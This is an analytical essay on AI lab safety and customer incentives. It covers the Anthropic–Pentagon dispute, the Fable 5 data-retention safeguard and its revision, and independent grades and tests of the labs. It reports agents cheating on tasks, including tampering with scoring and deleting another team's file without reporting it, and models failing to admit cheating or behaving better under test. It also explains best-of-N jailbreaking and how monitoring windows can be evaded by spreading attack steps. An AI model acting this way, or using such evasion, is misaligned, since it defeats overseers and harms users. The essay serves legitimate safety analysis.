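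Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a label Amodei described as reserved for American adversaries. Hegseth might instead invoke a law that could force the company to provide Claude without Anthropic's limits.

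Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Anthropic sued, arguing that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, and in late March won a temporary order pausing the ban (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). In August the same judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In late November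 the full appeals court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

The Pentagon acted partly as a customer, and its purchasing requirement worked against a safeguard. In January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Competition helped him because he could point to vendors that would accept his terms.

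A private customer unhappy with Anthropic's limits could have ended its contract, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. But the government also told thousands of other companies to stay away from Anthropic, which no private customer could do. The dispute therefore probably makes refusing a private customer look riskier than it is. The Pentagon itself remained interested in Anthropic's product and kept negotiating after the ban. By August, officials were discussing how to work with the company on a newer model, Mythos.

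### Downloads, cancellations and business payments

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates of the public reaction from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as the day before. US downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, when it became the top app in Apple's American store. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose 28 percent on Friday and 25 percent on Saturday, so some of the new users were paying.

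It is easy to read too much into these percentages. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, OpenAI would lose an extra 0.8 percent of its users over four days at three times that rate, which is about the average Sensor Tower found. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. The number of daily ChatGPT users in the US fell 13 percent on Saturday, but that Sunday it was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. Claude had also been climbing before the ban. It ranked 124th in the store on January 28 and had gained roughly a hundred places by February 22, although the last twenty or so places probably took far more downloads than the first hundred.

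Some consumers rewarded Anthropic or punished OpenAI within hours, but the dispute's effect on business customers is less clear. In February, Anthropic gained 4.9 points in Ramp's index, a record at the time, and OpenAI lost 1.5, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI lab. The dispute may not explain these changes, because most of the month had passed before it peaked. If businesses signed up at a steady rate, about four-fifths of Anthropic's gain came before the meeting on February 24.

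January's gain was 2.8 points. For the ban and OpenAI's agreement to explain the whole increase from January to February, they would have had to add about 2.1 points on a Friday evening and a Saturday, when few companies buy software. Earlier coverage of the negotiations may have influenced some buyers, but something else was clearly driving growth.

March fits the dispute better because Anthropic's gain rose to 6.3 points. If growth would otherwise have continued at February's pace, the dispute could account for about 1.4 of those points. This estimate is rough because growth was already accelerating and might have sped up or slowed down without the dispute. OpenAI's share stayed at about 35 percent in the first full month after its agreement. Its larger fall, of 2.9 points, came in April, but Ramp's change of method makes that figure uncertain. This looks more like businesses adding Anthropic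 than boycotting OpenAI.

Kharazian concluded that businesses "shrugged it off" in March, referring to the government's warning about Anthropic. That is a weaker claim than saying they admired Anthropic's refusal, since a company might ignore the Pentagon's label just because its programmers wanted Claude.

On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic loosened the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which concerns catastrophic risk. It held firm on military use that same week, and its adoption then grew faster than ever. Buyers may not have noticed the change to the pledge, or may not have cared about it. They may have cared more about the Pentagon dispute, or thought Anthropic was still more careful than its rivals. Payment data can't show which explanation is right. But if businesses had been paying for the pledge, one would expect many to leave over the change, and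 the data makes it unlikely that many did.

### Whether OpenAI copied Anthropic's limits

OpenAI's response was the closest this episode came to a rival copying a safeguard under public pressure. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract also let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of clause Anthropic had refused to accept without its exceptions. Critics objected that the government could still conduct mass surveillance under these terms, and on March 2 OpenAI announced new wording.

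| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, February 28 | What changed on March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as defined by existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from brokers |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until models are reliable and proper safeguards exist | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Nothing |
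| Intelligence agencies | Allows lawful foreign intelligence work | Handling of private information must follow existing law | Military agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters and staff with security clearances | Nothing |

The surveillance wording changed in substance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the first version covered only "private information", which would have let the Pentagon use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. Amodei had described this danger a few days earlier. But the new text still bans only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance and ties the ban to existing law, so a lot depends on how the government reads it. In The Intercept's (2026) view, OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week only raised more questions about how far the company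 would go along with the government.

OpenAI said that it would run its own filters on the Pentagon's use of its models and could check that nobody crossed its limits, whereas Anthropic had to trust its customer. If these controls work as described, OpenAI's limits on the military are easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Outsiders can't check, because the models run on classified systems.

OpenAI's March 2 change is more plausibly imitation than its original limits are. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had always shared Anthropic's worries, and if so, OpenAI didn't copy the original limits from anyone. Critics had learned from Anthropic's refusal what to ask for, and Altman went back to the Pentagon to renegotiate after what Axios calls a widespread backlash. He admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

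It is less clear that pressure from customers moved Altman. People were deleting ChatGPT that weekend, but he was also answering thousands of questions on social media, and he made his admission in a message to his own employees. Dario Amodei had listed employees ahead of customers among the pressures on a lab, and the two are hard to separate in this case. The episode also provides little evidence about business customers, who kept paying OpenAI at about the same rate through March.

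The change was also easy for OpenAI to make. The Pentagon agreed to it within days, and an official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI kept the "all lawful purposes" clause, and it might have lost the contract if it had dropped that clause.

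## The Claude Fable 5 safeguards that customers resisted

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, with two safeguards that made it less convenient for business customers. Companies had to let everything they sent the model and everything it answered be stored for 30 days, and the model passed some requests on sensitive subjects to a weaker one. Many customers objected to the storage rule, OpenAI advertised an alternative, and within three months Anthropic had revised the rule. The case shows how buyers and a rival responded to a precaution that inconvenienced buyers and partly protected other people.

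### The storage rule

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it only to vetted organizations.

Many companies that handle sensitive information had zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the vendor does not keep prompts or responses after processing. The new rule overrode those contracts for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced 30-day retention on every platform that offered the models, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that they could not opt out. If customers bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, their data was stored there rather than at Anthropic.

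The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, or for companies without zero data retention (ZDR). Companies with ZDR could keep ZDR by staying on an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, so they could reject the safeguard without leaving Anthropic.

Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it introduced the rule itself, for security reasons, and nothing in the public record suggests that a regulator imposed it. The rule is easy to mistake for a government requirement because the government briefly blocked the model's release and, as Forrester pointed out, the 30 days matched a White House order. But the order set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before launch, not for storing customers' conversations.

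### Why Anthropic wanted the data

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If one version in 200 works, an attacker who tries 500 has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. A system that stores requests can detect the pattern across them and block the account.

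Other attacks consist of steps that look harmless on their own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, an OpenAI product policy manager gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Stolen passwords and access keys pose a similar problem, because a thief's individual requests can look like the customer's own.

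The rule therefore served both kinds of safety. A bank benefits if its vendor notices that someone has stolen the bank's credentials or that an AI agent is breaking into its databases, but benefits much less if the vendor catches a different customer planning an attack on a hospital. But each company with ZDR had to give up its privacy terms for the sake of both.

Anthropic's staff could not read stored conversations by default. Approved reviewers could open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did so. However, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Anthropic also decided what counted as suspicious, so customers could not be sure in advance which of their conversations a reviewer might read.

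The case for storing data for some time is strong, but the case for 30 days is less clear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that Anthropic argued for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why it should be a month. With a shorter period, Anthropic might have caught most rapid attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, but missed slow ones.

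### Requests sent to a weaker model

Fable 5's second safeguard covers requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the system flags one of these as too risky, it sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead of letting Fable 5 answer, and notifies the user. According to Forrester, Anthropic says this happens in under 5 percent of sessions and that the system sometimes flags harmless requests because Anthropic tuned it cautiously.

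For most buyers, diversion is milder than a refusal because they still get an answer from a capable model. But an average can hide large differences between customers. Suppose 4 percent of customers are security or biology companies, and the system diverts 60 percent of their sessions and 1 percent of everyone else's. If all customers have the same number of sessions, the overall diversion rate is about 3.4 percent, even though the specialists lose the better model in most of their sessions.

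The 5 percent figure also isn't an over-refusal rate, which would count only harmless requests, because some of the diverted requests were presumably dangerous. To judge how much the safeguard hurts legitimate customers, we would need to know how many of the diverted requests were harmless and how much worse Opus 4.8's answers were.

Anthropic has dealt with complaints about refusals before. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier models had often refused harmless requests and advertised the new ones as less likely to. In the spring of 2026, it began blocking some cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.7. In *Claude Security is now in public beta*, Anthropic invited organizations whose legitimate work might be blocked to join a verification program. With Mythos 5, it takes this approach further by giving vetted defenders and researchers a version with some safeguards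 lifted.

These exemptions suggest that refusals damaged Anthropic's goodwill enough to be worth fixing, at least among specialists. They also show that a lab can keep a safeguard for the general public while removing it for the customers it hinders most. This makes the safeguard easier to maintain, and so easier for a rival to copy, but its value then depends on how well the lab vets the people it exempts.

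Little is known about how much refusals affect what companies buy. Anthropic has not published diversion rates by industry, and Ramp's spending data do not separate customers whose requests Fable 5 often diverted from those whose requests it rarely diverted. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was addressing feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards" when it released Fable 5.1, so customers evidently complained about the safeguards too. But the companies that publicly restricted or declined Fable 5 gave data retention as the reason, and none reportedly mentioned diverted requests.

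### How customers reacted

Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms, Reuters reported on June 10, citing The Verge. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the concern that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, a competitor might see confidential information about Microsoft or its customers during the investigation.

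Microsoft is not a typical customer, however. It competes with Anthropic, and it had separately decided to end its employees' licenses for Claude Code on June 30. It also offered Fable 5 to its own customers, through its cloud service and its subsidiary GitHub, while restricting the model internally. GitHub (2026) told users of Copilot, its programming assistant, that Fable 5 required data retention, unlike the other Claude models it offered.

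Willing reports that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy requirements, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. That is probably too sweeping, since the regulation lets vendors store data under certain conditions. According to Anthropic, a company that adds another vendor with access to sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Anthropic also says that other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and that its reviewers were not cleared to see them.

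The rule could also affect companies that had not chosen Fable 5 themselves. Forrester warned that any software supplier could switch to the model overnight, and advised clients to make suppliers disclose which models they used and how they handled data.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning problems, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Independent testers keep their questions secret so that labs can't train models on them. A retention rule meant as a safeguard can therefore make a model harder to check if it has no exception for testers.

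Some sophisticated buyers, however, accepted the argument for retention. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements that Anthropic chose for its help page, from the security chiefs of the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for "setting a strong standard".

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) includes a much harsher account from an adviser to companies on AI, who described an "almost allergic reaction" and said the industry "totally rejected" the rule. He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate the backlash. The article also reports a wider fear that AI labs were learning their customers' trade secrets. In July the chief executives of Microsoft and the software company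 Palantir warned businesses about this, although Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data. Some of the anger about retention was therefore probably distrust of AI labs in general, which would make it hard to persuade customers to accept even a well-justified safeguard.

Anthropic had foreseen a backlash. In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, it called retention "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and said the rule posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic expected to lose business over this safeguard and hoped that rivals would adopt it anyway, which is nearly the opposite of the founders' argument that customers reward safety and so push rivals to copy it.

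### What businesses spent on Fable 5

Few businesses relied heavily on Fable 5 at first. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5, over roughly its first month of use, accounted for 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 percent of spending on its models.

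Kharazian blamed the price. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Sol, which he considered nearly as useful. Judging by the figures, a Fable 5 token also cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. Many customers therefore had a cheaper Claude model that was good enough. He did not mention data retention in his analysis.

A rough calculation suggests that retention alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two flagships. Suppose that companies with ZDR accounted for 20 percent of spending on Anthropic's models and that all of them refused Fable 5. If they had instead bought it at the same rate as everyone else, Fable 5's share of spending would have risen from 11.4 to about 14 percent, well short of Sol's 23 percent. Retention could explain the whole gap only if companies with ZDR accounted for about half of the spending.

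Ramp has not reported how many of its customers have ZDR, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than in this example. Its sample probably includes few of the giant banks that objected most strongly. GitHub also interrupted early use when it suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, three days after the launch, following an announcement by Anthropic.

Later spending data would not isolate the effect of retention either. Anthropic announced its retreat on retention alongside Fable 5.1, which also addressed complaints about price and safeguards, so any of these changes could have caused a rise in sales. A better test would compare how customers with and without ZDR responded to the same model at the same price. Anthropic could make that comparison from its own records, but it has not published one.

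### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's revision

OpenAI announced an alternative on August 19, about a week after Anthropic's risk report. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that eligible customers could keep ZDR and introduced a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI noted that some recent models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. Forlini writes that OpenAI "saw an opening" to win customers.

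But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and it acknowledged that its existing safeguards for ZDR customers checked each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing was its way of looking for those risks without letting its employees read the conversations.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large banks and other critical companies helped specify who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. Help Net Security cautions that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the whole market.

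The systems differ from the June rule mainly in who keeps the data and who investigates.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The vendor, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
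| What software analyzes | Prompts and responses across many requests | Prompts and responses across related interactions | Prompts and responses across a rolling period |
| Who sees an alert | Anthropic | The customer sees all of it, OpenAI only its category and severity | The customer |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

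In both new systems, customers who hold the encryption keys can keep the vendor's employees from reading their conversations, but monitoring software from the vendor or its cloud partner must still decrypt the text to analyze it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this point and adds that neither company had published an independent audit of its design when it announced its system, so customers were relying on the labs' descriptions.

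Even basic terms were unclear. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says EFS customers must still keep the data for 30 days, whereas The Stack says they can apply their own retention policies. Anthropic refers only to a "rolling window". The difference matters for security because an attacker who knows the window is short can spread the steps of an attack further apart.

### What detection the labs gave up

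The biggest loss is probably human investigation by Anthropic. Under the June rule, its reviewers could open a flagged conversation and decide whether it was an attack or a false alarm. They might also recognize a method from an attack on another company. A bank's security team knows far more about the bank's work, but it sees only the bank's alerts.

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the difference in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the evidence and the vendor to hold only the alert. He thought OpenAI's design could work but that alerts would be difficult to verify. He also thought ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. With EFS, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's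 position.

Whether this weakens protection depends on who is doing wrong. If a thief has stolen a company's access key, or the company's own AI agent has broken into an internal database, the company has a strong reason to investigate quickly and may well respond better than Anthropic could.

The arrangement is weaker when the customer is responsible. A company that uses a model to attack others would receive the warning about its own attack. An honest company might also hesitate to report an employee if that would embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits. In theory, OpenAI's design guards against this better, because OpenAI learns each alert's category and severity and can cut off a customer without reading the conversation. Anthropic says its automated enforcement continues, but its public account of EFS does not explain what happens when a customer ignores an alert.

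Attacks that involve several companies may also be harder to detect. An operation described in Anthropic's September threat report targeted about 50 organizations, and its AI agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If software analyzes each customer's records in a separate account, it could miss an attacker who uses a different company's stolen key for each step. The labs may be able to combine warning signs without combining the conversations, but they have not explained how.

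Finally, a lab that cannot study real attacks finds it harder to improve its defenses. According to Forrester, Anthropic wanted the retained data partly to find new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. Under EFS, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations or use them to train the classifiers that detect misuse. Customers who dislike having harmless requests diverted may therefore have delayed a fix.

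### The rollouts up to December

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described this as a public beta of EFS. The beta covered Anthropic's platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft's to follow.

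When EFS finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can feed the case into the software it already uses to track threats, then look up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and need staff to handle the alerts.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists the 30-day rule as the default for Fable 5 and its successors, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Eligible customers can use these models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal business applications until they move to EFS. Anthropic describes this exception as temporary and reserves the right to change or withdraw it.

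OpenAI's promise has limits too. According to its developer documentation as of November, OpenAI offers ZDR with Private Safety Processing to approved customers who set up their own storage. But it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. OpenAI would then store those customers' conversations in encrypted form and exclude them from human review unless the law required it. This arrangement used to be called "Eyes Off", so it may well predate the August announcement.

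A separate clause lets OpenAI keep a specific customer's flagged conversations and have its staff read them if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. For that customer, this would resemble Anthropic's June rule, which applied to everyone. OpenAI's case-by-case approach is much easier to sell, but it works only if OpenAI already has some reason to suspect the customer.

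### Did customers weaken the safeguard?

Customers disliked the safeguard, OpenAI used their complaints to promote its own service, and Anthropic gave up the right to read many customers' flagged conversations. This can be read as customers forcing a careful lab to weaken a safeguard while a rival profited. The timing seems to fit that reading, because Bloomberg reported Anthropic's change of plan the day after OpenAI's announcement.

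But OpenAI's announcement can't have been the original cause. Help Net Security reports that the banks' representatives had spent months working with Anthropic, so the work must have begun well before August 19. OpenAI was already testing its own system with early customers by then. Competition may have made Anthropic offer better terms or announce them sooner, but both labs were responding to similar objections from buyers.

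There is also little sign that OpenAI benefited much. It gained slightly less than Anthropic in Ramp's index between July and October. However, the index would miss a few large banks moving their spending, and ZDR mattered most to those customers. Forlini reports that some companies were instead looking at open models, which they can run on their own equipment. That could be worse for public safety, because no lab would monitor those models.

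On the other reading, customers pushed both labs toward monitoring that regulated companies could accept. Before June, both labs checked ZDR customers' requests mostly one at a time. By late November, both had systems that could look for patterns across requests while leaving the data under the customer's control. Stripe, which had endorsed the June rule, also welcomed EFS because it let Stripe keep the logs in its own cloud account. A bank that refuses Fable 5 gains nothing from the model's strict safeguard, so a somewhat weaker system that the bank will use may protect more activity overall.

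The second reading fits the evidence better, but under it customers are responsible mainly for the privacy protections. Companies with ZDR objected to losing it, and nothing suggests that they threatened to leave OpenAI because it lacked monitoring across requests. OpenAI could have satisfied them with ordinary ZDR alone. It said it added the monitoring because more capable models create risks that single-request checks miss, which was also Anthropic's reason.

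Customers influenced which kind of monitoring survived. They accepted a system that warns them about stolen credentials and misbehaving agents, and that also looks for attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. Monitoring that protects the public spread more easily once it was part of a service that protected the buyer. Customers most resisted review by outsiders, which the public would need most if a customer were the attacker.

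The move to better monitoring is also incomplete. Customers with temporary ZDR have little commercial reason to adopt EFS, since they would have to pay for storage and investigate alerts. Until they switch or Anthropic withdraws the temporary terms, they can use its most capable publicly available model without the stored record that the June rule was meant to create.

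## Independent tests of whether a safety reputation matches safety practice

Customers can reward the safer lab only if they know which one it is. Outside experts now grade the labs' conduct, test their models for misbehavior and sometimes review confidential evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI do much better than xAI on both the grades and the tests. But the grades and tests differ on which of those two is safer, and that is the comparison many business buyers face.

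### Grades for the labs' conduct

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. FLI gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, and FLI averaged their grades.

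FLI's 2026 AI Safety Index supports Anthropic's reputation for safety. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic led in five of the six areas. FLI also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct, and it did not include Anthropic in that criticism.

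The exception was risk assessment, where OpenAI led because it ran a broader set of tests and used a more diverse group of outside testers. Testing for dangerous capabilities is one of the main catastrophic-risk practices, so a buyer who cared most about it and chose by reputation would have picked the wrong lab. The panel was also unimpressed with Anthropic's military work, despite the limits the company had defended against the Pentagon, and recommended stronger safeguards. No company scored above a C- on plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, so even Anthropic, which ranked first, may fall far short of what the reviewers consider safe.

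The index has several weaknesses as a guide for buyers. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. If three of the seven reviewers had graded Anthropic one letter lower throughout, it would have fallen behind OpenAI. One reviewer runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". But a strict panel lowers every company's grades and is less likely to change their ranking.

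A bigger problem is that labs can improve their grades partly by publishing documents. FLI suggests ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and its advice to several starts with publishing a full safety framework. The grades could therefore reward the kind of publicity label that was more profitable than real practice in the earlier example. FLI recognizes the danger and says existing frameworks "have weak teeth". Secrecy can also affect the grades. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies in the previous edition answered the survey, which left reviewers to judge the others on public material alone.

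Anthropic also led that edition, but the order further down changed a lot between editions. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Tests of how models behave

FLI mainly grades companies, whereas the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests their models. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the tracker in December 2026. The start-up writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that labs can't train on them.

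*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

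OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

The order at the top is less certain than it looks, because each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. A single scenario could explain the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7.

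The results also show that a lab's name is a poor guide to how a particular model performs. Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a far wider gap than the one between the best models from the three leading labs.

An earlier British test put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran older models through cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action that was outside the task or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1 percent of the time and three OpenAI models cheated between 11.4 and 14.1 percent of the time. Chance could explain the gap between Opus 4.7 and the best of the OpenAI models. The institute also found that models described cheating as wrong less than half the time and did not reliably admit to it when asked, so a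 buyer can't rely on asking an agent how often it cheats.

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against biological and chemical weapons are more relevant to catastrophic risk. Attackers got past the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9 percent of single attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2 percent. That difference matters less when attackers make the kind of repeated attempts that Anthropic's storage rule was meant to catch. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 77 percent chance of getting past OpenAI's safeguards at least once and about a 96 percent chance with Google's. A test of single attempts can't measure how well a lab detects and blocks people who keep trying.

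### Why the rankings disagree

| Developer | FLI grade for conduct, July 2026 | Gray Swan cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

A lab can train a well-behaved model and still have weak rules about when to stop a release. FLI recommends that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to override an internal safety group, but that change would not affect how GPT-6.2 Astra handles a full disk. FLI also stopped collecting evidence more than five months before OpenAI released that model.

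Commercial incentives probably contribute as well. An agent that deletes a customer's files or fakes a result harms the customer, so a lab has good reason to stop it from cheating. The economic models predict that rivals will compete on this kind of safety. OpenAI's low cheating rate fits that prediction, but we can't tell from the figures whether customers caused it. Buyers have much less reason to care who can override an internal safety group, so labs could end up with similar AI models but still behave quite differently.

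Cheating may still matter to the public. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating is a warning about how a model will act when the stakes are higher. If so, customer pressure to reduce cheating could also reduce some catastrophic risks. But a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this among the limits of its assessment, and the same problem could affect Gray Swan's results.

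### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic argued in its report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It claimed that the models were probably not very good at acting in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit any damage.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples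 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement therefore does little to help someone choose a careful vendor. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a careless lab's equally capable model is safe for the same reason. This protection will also weaken as models improve. The monitoring finding is more worrying for the customer argument, because a customer who read only the public report would have thought too well of Anthropic.

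This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR's other reviews reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

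In November, with much more access, METR again agreed that the risk from automated research was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, even from a safety perspective, but the redactions leave customers relying on METR's judgment.

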